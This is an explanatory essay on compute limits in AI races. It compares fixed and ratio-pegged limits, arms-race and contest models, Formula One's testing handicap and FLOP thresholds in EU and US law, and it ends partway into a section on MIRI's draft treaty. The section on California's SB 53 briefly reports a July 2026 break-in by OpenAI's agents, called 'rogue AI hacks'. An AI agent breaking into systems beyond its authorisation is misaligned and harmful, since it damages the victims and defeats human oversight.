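# Relative and Absolute Compute Limits in AI Races

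## What a compute limit is and what it can be tied to

A compute limit is a rule on how much computing power, or compute, a country or company may put into artificial intelligence. Compute covers training a model, running it for users, and the experiments behind the next one. Some limits are fixed numbers, while others are set as a share or multiple of something else and change with it. The European Union's AI Act uses a fixed number. American export rules of January 2026 let Chinese customers buy up to half as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as American customers do, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026).

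The choice between a fixed limit and one written as a share has large effects because AI computing capacity is growing so fast. The world's total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a fixed limit that looks loose today will become restrictive within a year or two, while a limit written as a share may never do so.

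### Why limit compute

AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that this makes compute the easiest of the three to govern. Training a leading model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Sellers can withhold chips, and inspectors can count chips and the operations they perform. A handful of companies dominate the key steps in making chips, so a government that wants to restrict supply has few companies to monitor.

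Compute is also expensive, so a limit on it doesn't affect most people. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that the chip time for a final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. Real projects cost more, because the estimate assumes a low rental price and leaves out staff and earlier experiments. A limit in that range therefore affects well-funded developers but not university groups.

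The third and weakest reason is that more compute tends to produce more capable models. Observed regularities known as scaling laws link training compute to a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each of these relationships is loose, and Heim and Koessler describe training compute as a "very crude proxy for risk".

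The relationship between compute and capability also changes over time, because algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, keeps improving. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that reaching the same capability takes about six times less compute each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations now would need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and under 3 × 10^24 in two. Some frontier models already appear to fall under the best-known thresholds. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took this as bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters of chips. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that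 the statement covers only "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more. That seems right, but it answers the concern only if the largest models are the only ones worth worrying about.

Limits can also be tied to measures closer to capability, such as loss. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A loss limit would at least account for better algorithms, since they also lower loss. But loss is measured after the first stage of training, so it does not reflect the reinforcement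 learning that later teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. Compute remains part of these debates largely because regulators can measure it early and from outside, without seeing a company's secrets.

### A training run, a stock of chips, a single chip

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. People measure a training run by the total FLOP it uses and hardware by the FLOP it can perform each second, and the two are easy to confuse. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore take one A100 about ten thousand years, or ten thousand A100s about one year.

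The most familiar kind of compute limit applies to the training run, but it leaves much uncovered. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of how governments might regulate AI models in use, found that no existing training-compute threshold regime addresses inference, the running of a finished model. It also lists ways to get frontier capabilities from a training run that stays under the threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or giving the finished model more compute for each problem. A limit on training runs also doesn't cover research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that if a rule delays only the training runs, researchers will keep improving the software, and the unused improvements will accumulate into a "software overhang". Progress could then come in a burst when the next run is approved.

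A limit on the compute stock applies to all of these uses at once. The stock is all the AI chips a country or company has, weighted by their performance, and analysts usually express it as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's stock at around 20 million. The drawback is that the figure depends heavily on how the chips are counted. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by owner instead and gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025. AI Frontiers puts the American lead between 9 and 12 to 1.

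How chips are weighted also matters. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a recent year while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, because newer chips improved more at running agents than at raw arithmetic. Two governments that agreed on a limit for the stock of compute but weighted chips differently could disagree, in good faith, about whether either had broken it.

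The third thing a compute limit can be tied to is the single chip. US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. A TPP limit is easy to check against a data sheet, but it controls only the quality of chips, not the number. A buyer who cannot get the best chip can buy more of the second best, and AI Frontiers points out that many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still run on H200s, although Nvidia has since released its more powerful Blackwell chips.

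### Thresholds and caps

Most compute limits in force are thresholds, levels of compute above which a developer takes on some duty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a "simple decision rule" that compares a quantity with a value and puts whoever exceeds it under more scrutiny. The EU has such a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order had one at 10^26. A developer who exceeds such a threshold has to report, test or secure the model, but may continue developing it.

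A cap is a level that nobody subject to it may exceed. It can be a legal prohibition or be built into the hardware. For example, Sastry and colleagues discuss a physical limit on the networking between chips, which would stop anyone from joining too many of them into one machine. Some proposals fall between a cap and a threshold. A rule that halts every training run above a given size until the developer has put certain safeguards in place is a cap for developers who have not done so and a threshold for those who have.

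Compute has to be a much better measure of risk for a cap than for a threshold that only triggers further checks. Heim and Koessler recommend pairing crude proxies with light, reversible requirements. They would use a compute threshold only as a first filter, then test the model itself to decide what the developer must do next. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some extra paperwork and testing. A cap set at the same level would forbid that model, and it would also allow a dangerous model that needed less compute.

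### Four kinds of peg

An absolute limit is a threshold or cap stated as a fixed number, like the 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act. Somebody has to revise it as the technology changes, and whether to raise or lower it is disputable. Heim and Koessler see reason to lower thresholds over time, because better algorithms get more capability from the same compute. They also see reason to raise them, because falling compute prices bring ever smaller developers into scope and experience may show that models of a given size are safe.

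A relative limit is set as a share or multiple of another quantity, called the peg, so the limit changes when the peg does. The peg can be a rival's capacity. For example, US Representative John Moolenaar wants officials to approve chip exports to China only while American data-centre compute is at least ten times China's. The peg can also be the developer's own total capacity, as in Lifland's example of holding AI research and development to 10% of a company's compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) works out how a company might log and disclose such a share.

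Finally, a limit can be tied to the developer's own previous model. Such a rule might cap each training run at three times the FLOP of the one before. The closest example in practice is a promise measured in days rather than FLOP. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes and derides Anthropic's promise that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

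Some pegs combine these types. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) considers thresholds that follow the largest model anyone has trained, so the peg is the leading developer's own last model for that developer and a rival's model for everyone else. In one version, new duties would apply to any model within a factor of ten of the largest. If the largest is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 and a new model of 10^26 FLOP is in scope. If the frontier then grows fivefold in a year, which is about the trend Epoch AI reports, the threshold rises to 2.5 × 10^26, and an identical model trained then would be out of scope despite being no less dangerous. The rule keeps the regulator's attention on the leading developers, but models at any given level of capability fall out of scope as the frontier grows.

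### A small example

Suppose country A has 100 units of compute and country B has 10, and that without any limit both would triple their stocks in a year. The 10-to-1 ratio is close to recent estimates for the United States and China, and the tripling is close to the growth of the world's stock.

| Rule | Permitted at the start | Permitted after a year | Held after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | anything | anything | A 300, B 30 |
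| Fixed cap of 50 on each country | A 50, B 50 | A 50, B 50 | A 50, B 30 |
| Cap on B of 10% of A | B 10 | B 30 | A 300, B 30 |
| Cap on A of ten times B | A 100 | A 300 | A 300, B 30 |

The fixed cap constrains A immediately. A must retire half its chips or, if the rule forbids only additions, stay at 100 while B grows. The cap does not constrain B until B reaches 50, after about a year and a half. If A retires half its chips, its lead shrinks from 10:1 to 5:3 by the end of the first year, and the countries are equal when B reaches the cap.

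The two relative caps permit exactly what would have happened anyway, but their effects differ when the countries grow at different speeds. If B tries to grow fivefold, to 50, while A triples, the cap on B stops it at 30. The cap on A does not restrain B, and it raises A's own allowance to 500. If A tries to grow fivefold while B triples, the cap on A stops it at 300, whereas the cap on B lets B go as high as 50. Each cap restrains only the country it names, and it rises whenever the other country adds compute.

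Negotiators can close that loophole by fixing totals as well as proportions, as the naval powers did when they limited the battleship tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. A 10:1 ratio with ceilings of 100 for A and 10 for B would keep both countries where they started.

### Level, gap or speed

A compute limit can be meant to hold down the level of capability that AI systems reach, to slow the growth of that capability, or to control the gap between rivals.

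A fixed cap is the obvious tool for limiting the level, but capability can still grow while compute is held constant. If Epoch AI's figure of a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency applied to all of A's compute, which is a rough assumption, A's 50 units would do next year what 300 units do today. A would be far less capable than it would have been without the cap, but still more capable than it is now.

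When a limit is tied to the gap between two countries, much depends on what gap policymakers want. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said the United States would keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, whereas AI Frontiers recommends a fixed, favourable ratio of about 8 or 9 to 1. In the example, the relative caps hold the ratio at 10 to 1 while the difference between the countries widens from 90 units to 270, and both end the year with three times the compute. That may satisfy a government that cares only about its lead, but a government that fears what the most powerful systems could do, whoever owns them, gains nothing from it.

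Pacing, as AI companies and their critics now call it, concerns the speed of AI development. Lifland defines it as intervening to delay when AI systems of a given capability appear. Limits tied to a developer's own capacity or its own last model are mostly pacing measures. If a company has 100 units of compute and may use 10% of it for research, it has 10 units for research this year and 30 next year if its stock triples. Its research is slower than it would have been without the limit, but still accelerates. A limit on how far each model may exceed the last controls the size of each step, and the speed then depends on how often the developer builds a new model.

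The aims can also conflict. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for speed limits on frontier developers and for maintaining export controls against China. Speed limits applied only to American companies would reduce the lead that the export controls are meant to protect.

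## What models of arms races predict about ratio limits

Between the world wars, the English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson modelled arms races in which each country builds in response to the other's stock. His two equations are still the usual starting point for the subject. They show when two countries that each peg their stock to the other's will reach stable levels, and when their stocks will keep growing.

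### Richardson's equations

Let x be country A's stock of arms and y country B's. Richardson's model is:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a country's stock of arms grows. The terms ky and lx represent each country's reaction to its rival, where k measures how strongly A builds in response to B's arms and l measures how strongly B builds in response to A's. The terms ax and by represent the cost and fatigue that slow the buildup, which increase with a country's own stock. The constants g and h represent grievances, which would keep a country building even if its rival had no arms.

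The race settles at a finite level if ab > kl, meaning that the product of the two countries' restraint coefficients exceeds the product of their reaction coefficients. If kl is larger and the grievances, g and h, are positive, both stocks grow without end. Small changes near the boundary have large effects. For example, if a and b are 1 and g and h are 10, both countries stop at 20 units when k and l are 0.5, stop at 100 when k and l are 0.9, and never stop when k and l are 1.1.

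If the grievances are zero, A stops building when x = (k/a)y. So k/a is the multiple of B's stock that A wants to hold, and l/b is the multiple of A's stock that B wants to hold. The stability condition is that the product of these two multiples is below 1.

Richardson described his equations as an account of what people would do if they did not stop to think. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a time lag in each country's response, an idea it traces to an earlier author named Hill, and notes that the original model suited an era when arms races took years. But Richardson's equations do not include what the arms are for. To judge whether a country would accept a ratio limit, we also need to know how its chance of winning depends on both countries' stocks of arms.

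### Ratio or difference

Economists call the link between resources and the chance of winning a contest success function. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two standard versions. In the older one, from the economist Gordon Tullock, A's chance depends on the ratio of the stocks:

p = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

The exponent m sets how much an advantage counts. In Hirshleifer's alternative, the chance depends on the difference between the stocks:

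p = 1 / (1 + e^(c(B − A)))

Here c plays the same role as m. The table starts from the earlier 100:10 split, with m = 1 and c = 0.04, a value from Hirshleifer's examples.

| Change | Stocks (A:B) | A's chance, ratio form | A's chance, difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100:10 | 90.9% | 97.3% |
| Both cut by nine tenths | 10:1 | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| Both give up 5 units | 95:5 | 95.0% | 97.3% |
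| Both triple | 300:30 | 90.9% | over 99.9% |

If the ratio form is right, A can accept a proportional cut of any depth without changing its odds of winning, and this one saves it the cost of 90 units. If the difference form is right, the same cut lowers A's chance of winning from near certainty to slightly above even, so A should refuse it. A would instead want both sides to give up equal amounts, but B has only 10 units to give up.

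The last row matters more for AI, where stocks are growing. A fixed 10:1 ratio lets both sides triple their stocks, which doesn't change the odds in the ratio form but improves the leader's odds in the difference form. A follower that thinks the difference form applies should therefore object to a fixed ratio, even though its share never falls.

How much a cut lowers the leader's chance of winning depends on c. If c is 0.4 instead of 0.04, A still wins 97.3% of the time at 10:1. The difference form rules out only cuts so deep that luck could outweigh the remaining lead.

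Deep cuts also increase how much B gains from cheating in both versions. In the ratio form, one hidden unit raises B's chance by 0.8 percentage points at 100:10 and by 7.6 points at 10:1. In the difference form, the gains are about 0.1 and 1.0 points. So a leader who accepts the odds after a proportional cut still needs much better inspection to be sure of keeping them.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited war under idealised conditions, with full information and an open battlefield. He preferred the difference form where the losing side has refuges, information is poor and the winner tires. He also pointed out that two disarmed rivals can never stay disarmed in the ratio form, because whichever builds the first unit raises its chance of winning from 50% to 100%. In the difference form with c = 0.04 and a prize worth 100, the first unit raises that chance by only one percentage point,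 which is worth no more than the unit costs, so peace can last.

Economists have not settled on either form. In a survey of contest functions, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya consider four ways of deriving them and find that all four can produce the family containing the ratio form. In *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, Ewerhart and Sun reply in effect that the difference form may be equally plausible, depending on the application.

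Scaling laws give some reason to favor the ratio form for compute. They very roughly suggest that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to capability, which makes capability the logarithm of compute. If so, and if the odds depend on the difference in capability, replacing A and B in Hirshleifer's formula with their logarithms gives Tullock's formula, with m equal to c. A 10:1 lead would then give the same odds whether the leader has 10 units of compute or 100.

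The assumption that only the ratio of compute matters fails if a decisive capability requires a minimum amount of compute. Suppose automating AI research takes 50 units. If A has 100 units and B has 10, only A can do it. Cutting both by 90% leaves them with 10 and 1, so neither can, and A loses its advantage even though the ratio is unchanged.

A country may also care about its rival's capability more or less than about its own. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus the product of its rival's capability and a "rivalry coefficient". If capability is the logarithm of compute, proportional cuts leave both states' security unchanged when the coefficient is 1, increase it when the coefficient is above 1, and reduce it when the coefficient is below 1. The leader and the follower could therefore both favor a proportional cut, or both oppose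 it, despite their unequal positions.

### Pegging each side to the other

The relative caps in the earlier example restrained one country at a time. Suppose instead that A may hold at most r times B's stock and B at most s times A's:

A ≤ rB and B ≤ sA

Putting the second rule into the first gives A ≤ rsA. What happens next depends on the product rs.

If rs is below 1, the only stock that satisfies the rule is zero. For example, suppose r is 10 and s is 0.08, and A starts with 100 and B with 10. B must cut to 8, so A must cut to 80, and B must then cut again to 6.4. Each round removes a fifth of what is left, so both countries' stocks approach zero.

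If rs is exactly 1, as with r = 10 and s = 0.1, the two rules together require A to hold exactly ten times as much as B. They fix the ratio but not the level, so 10:1, 100:10 and 10,000:1,000 all comply. Neither country can add a chip unless the other adds its share at the same time. The arrangement is also fragile if the countries count differently. If each counts the other's chips as 10% fewer than the owner does, the effective multiples are 9 and 0.09. Their product is 0.81, so two governments that both mean to comply will each find the other in breach until the counting changes.

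If rs is above 1, the rules allow a band of ratios, from 1/s to r, however large the stocks are. With r = 10 and s = 0.125, A may hold between 8 and 10 times as much as B. This leaves room for counting errors, but it also lets both countries keep adding to their stocks. From 80:10, A may go to 100, which allows B to go to 12.5, which allows A to go to 125. If both want to grow, each country's increase raises the other's limit, and the permitted stocks keep rising by a quarter per round unless at least one stock has a ceiling.

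#### When the pegs are minimums

Countries often treat a ratio as the least they will accept. Britain's fleet standard against Germany before 1914 was a demand of this kind. If A insists on at least r times B, and B on at least s times A, the inequalities turn round:

A ≥ rB and B ≥ sA

Now A ≥ rsA, so the demands are compatible at any level above zero only if rs is 1 or less. Suppose A wants twice B's stock, and B wants 60% of A's. A's demand leaves B with at most 50%, so they cannot both be satisfied. The product is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and each round of catching up multiplies both stocks by 1.2:

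| Round | B builds to | A builds to |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 120 |
| 2 | 72 | 144 |
| 3 | 86.4 | 172.8 |
| 4 | 103.7 | 207.4 |

After four rounds both stocks have doubled, and after thirteen they have grown more than tenfold. Each round ends with A back at its 2:1 ratio and B dissatisfied again, so neither has gained anything from the spending.

This is Richardson's runaway race with r in place of k/a and s in place of l/b. His drag terms suggest that it might end when one side runs out of money or decides that a lower multiple is enough. Even a small concession could end it. If B settled for 50%, the product of r and s would be 1, and both sides could stop building at the starting level.

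The same two numbers have a different effect as caps. With r = 2 and s = 0.6, A may hold between 1.67 and 2 times B's stock, so 100:50 and 100:60 would each satisfy both rules. A treaty that names a ratio therefore has to make clear whether it is a maximum, and the signatories have to believe that it is one, because a country that reads its cap as an entitlement will build up to it.

### Does a narrow lead make developers careless?

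In the models discussed so far, the only cost of a race is money. In AI, the larger worry is that rivals will skimp on safety. A ratio limit affects this risk by keeping the gap between rivals wide or narrow.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and otherwise it causes a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between that team and the winner. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0.

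When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. The second team can always win by cutting its safety below the leader's by the size of the lead, but it will do so only if that risky victory is worth more to it than letting the leader win. The leader therefore picks the highest safety level at which overtaking isn't worth it. At maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 40% with a lead of 0.6, 70% with a lead of 0.3, and 100% with a tie. Halving the enmity lowers the risk at a lead of 0.3 to 40%.

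In this model, the risk of disaster depends on the difference between the teams' capabilities. If a treaty cut the capabilities of two teams from 1.0 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.01, the lead would shrink from 0.9 to 0.09, and at maximum enmity the chance of disaster would rise from 10% to 91%. But if capability is the logarithm of compute, cutting both teams' compute by the same proportion does not change the lead. So whether the lead depends on the ratio or the difference in compute determines both whether proportional cuts are safe and whether the leader will accept them.

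Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reached a different result in *Safety Not Guaranteed* by letting states wait. Two states learn about a technology, moving at random through three levels of knowledge. At each point a state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Deploying the most capable version is the most dangerous choice, but a state at the top level of knowledge can deploy without risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

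Here a state that has fallen behind can be the greatest danger. If enmity is high and its inferior technology has a fair chance of winning, it gambles on deploying that technology early, with little understanding of it. If it catches up, it can reach the same performance more safely, and the overall risk falls. If enmity is moderate, or the state is too weak to win by gambling, it holds off while it is behind, and the risk rises when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are far behind give up, and runners who are neck and neck fear being caught cheating, but a runner who is only somewhat behind may see a short cut as the only way to win.

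The two models disagree mainly because they give the follower different options. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the follower never wins when capabilities are public, so the danger comes from a leader who feels pressured. *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives the follower a real chance of winning from behind, and ignorance makes its attempt more dangerous. Limiting a rival to a tenth of one's compute is reassuring in both models if a tenth is too little to win with. But if a tenth is enough for a desperate attempt, and the limit itself has increased the enmity, *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives reason to worry.

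#### Newer models and an experiment

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that rivals can be careful even when they are tied. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, while a safety threshold rises steadily on its own. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low, but racing is no longer an equilibrium when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

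In the careful equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races, while the leader stops at a chosen distance above the threshold and waits until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level, both pause if they are not too far above the threshold. A tie is safer in this model than in *Racing to the Precipice* because the firms can see each other's progress and respond. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

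The danger of a close race also depends on what a lab would gain from a lead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal labs that race through the final stretch of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. If every lab had to publish its findings immediately, they would slow to that same pace without the rule, because none could get ahead. In this model, a tie is dangerous only when a lab can break it by speeding up. The timings and probabilities come largely from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

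In an older model by the economist Rasmusen, the leader in an innovation race tries harder than the follower, but both try hardest when they are even. This supports the worry about ties that can be broken. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) add that firms are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are similar. They also describe the opposite failure, in which firms hold back to let a rival run the first experiment.

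*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to prefer an unequal compute ratio in an agreement between countries. A follower six months behind gets most of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and it gains less from them as it catches up. It would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, but only 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader. Equal compute would therefore leave less time to respond to a secret advance, and deterring such an advance would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

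In the same model, a ratio may not be enough. In the baseline, both countries' research capacity grows at the same rate throughout a pause in AI development, much as it would under a fixed compute ratio without a ceiling. After two years, the follower's catch-up time drops from 12 months to under 6, because the extra compute would speed up a secret programme. In Gan's example, voluntary cooperation stops being worthwhile for the two countries after about 19 months.

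Lower totals do not guarantee lower risk either. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner, but can make it more or less dangerous, depending on the size of the market. In this model, a cap that shrinks every firm's resources would delay AGI, but in some markets it would also reduce the safety work done on each system.

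Rivals would also learn where they stand if compute were counted for a ratio limit, which could raise or lower the risk of disaster. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is a half if nobody knows any team's capability and two thirds if everyone knows them all. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) describes ways that information can instead reduce risk. A state that overestimates its rival may neglect safety to keep up, and one that learns it is far behind may drop out.

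In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager also study a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when the rewards of winning are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is in a middle range.

There is little evidence from human participants. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found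 no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups.

Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, which fits the idea of a frustrated laggard. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after their planned tests had failed, and the effect of position was significant in only one of their two fullest regressions. A rival's last move predicted players' choices more reliably, since they tended to answer an unsafe choice with one of their own. The setbacks also affected only the player who suffered them, whereas in most AI race models the danger falls on everybody.

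### Limits that tighten for the leader: Formula One

Rule-makers who want a close race can give the leader a smaller allowance than its rivals. Formula One has done this since 2021. The lower a team stands in the championship, the more wind tunnel testing and compute for airflow simulations it may use to improve its car's aerodynamics.

The current scale is in the FIA's *2026 Formula 1* (2026), the operational regulations of the sport's governing body. The champion gets 70% of a common base, and each place below adds five percentage points, up to 115% for the team in tenth or lower and for any new team. These are the limits for one testing period, of which there are six a year:

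| Championship position | Share of base | Wind-tunnel runs | Hours with wind on | New shapes simulated | Compute (million unit-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 70% | 224 | 56 | 1,400 | 4.2 |
| 4th | 85% | 272 | 68 | 1,700 | 5.1 |
| 7th | 100% | 320 | 80 | 2,000 | 6.0 |
| 10th or lower | 115% | 368 | 92 | 2,300 | 6.9 |

Unit-hours are the number of hours a processor core runs, multiplied by its clock speed in gigahertz. The base of 6 million unit-hours would keep about 1,400 cores at 3 gigahertz busy for two months. Teams must declare the machines they use, and work by contractors counts against the team's limit. The rules also provide for periodic revision of the simulation limits, which become outdated as simulation methods advance. Better algorithms create the same problem for fixed limits on AI compute.

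Each team's testing allowance is pegged to its rank. For the first three periods of a year, the FIA uses the previous season's final order, and for the last three it uses the order at the end of the third period. A team that leads by one point therefore gets the same cut as a team that leads by two hundred, and just before a reset, a team can gain five percentage points of testing by dropping one place. Unlike a pair of mutual caps, this scale cannot ratchet upwards, because with ten teams the shares always add up to 925% of the base.

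Evidence that the scale has narrowed the gaps between teams is weak. According to Formula 1's explainer, the scale became steeper in 2022, when the top team's allowance fell to 70%. McLaren started 2025 with that smallest allowance and was still the "runaway" leader at mid-season, while Alpine was last, according to Motorsport Week's *Could the F1 grid be reshaped by the reset of aerodynamic testing*. McLaren won the 2025 championship, so it also began 2026 under the tightest limits, according to The Race's *The aero restrictions each F1 team will face in 2026*.

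McLaren might have won by more without the scale, so its dominance doesn't prove that the scale failed. The sport also introduced a spending cap in 2021 and redesigned its cars in 2022, which makes the effect of the testing limits hard to isolate. The limits may matter most before a change in the design rules, when every team has more to learn. Alpine and Aston Martin gained most from the mid-2025 reset, ahead of the new rules for 2026, according to The Race's *Winners and losers from F1's 2026 aero testing limits reshuffle*.

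Simple arithmetic also suggests a modest effect. The last team is allowed 64% more testing than the first. If progress rises with the square root of testing, as Gan assumes for research compute, the last team would improve only 28% faster, not counting differences in skill or equipment quality.

A similar rule for AI would be much harsher on the leader than the percentages suggest, because Formula One applies them to a common base, which two countries with 100 and 10 units of compute don't have. If they agreed on a base of 50 units and used Formula One's extremes of 70% and 115%, the leader could keep 35 units and the follower could grow to 57.5. In Tullock's ratio form with m = 1, the leader's chance of winning would then fall from 91% to 38%. Racing teams accept such a handicap partly because there is another championship next year, but a government that expects the AI race to be decided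 once would have no later chance to regain its lead.

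## Fixed FLOP thresholds in laws and draft treaties

The main AI laws that refer to training compute set a fixed threshold, measured in operations and the same for every developer, above which duties such as reporting and testing apply. No AI law handicaps the leading developer the way Formula One handicaps its champion. Fixed caps on training have so far appeared only in draft treaties.

### Thresholds in European and American law

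The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, work to reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite passing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation, and the Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

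President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its main threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, which no known model had reached at the time. Companies training a model above that threshold had to report their plans, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An export rule from the last days of the Biden administration used the same 10^26 threshold for the weights of closed models, but exempted any model trained with less compute than the largest openly published one, so the threshold would have started to rise once an open model passed 10^26. The Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025.

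The threshold of 10^26 operations remains in state law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that amount, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of such models must publish information about them and report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. New York adopted the same threshold. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. The paper favours transparency rules on the grounds that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive ones.

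Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but the cost threshold would have risen only with inflation. By Heim and Koessler's estimate, 10^26 operations cost $70 million, so a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach the $100 million threshold. That number would have risen as computing became cheaper.

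SB 53 is harder to update. A state department will recommend changes to the definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. California (2025) concedes in the law that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be needed. The law also failed to cover the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, as reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In November, the Governor of California proposed mandatory safety standards and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). That would be a true cap, but on an activity rather than an amount of compute.

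### A ban above 10^24

The most detailed draft of a compute cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligent AI built with today's methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades.

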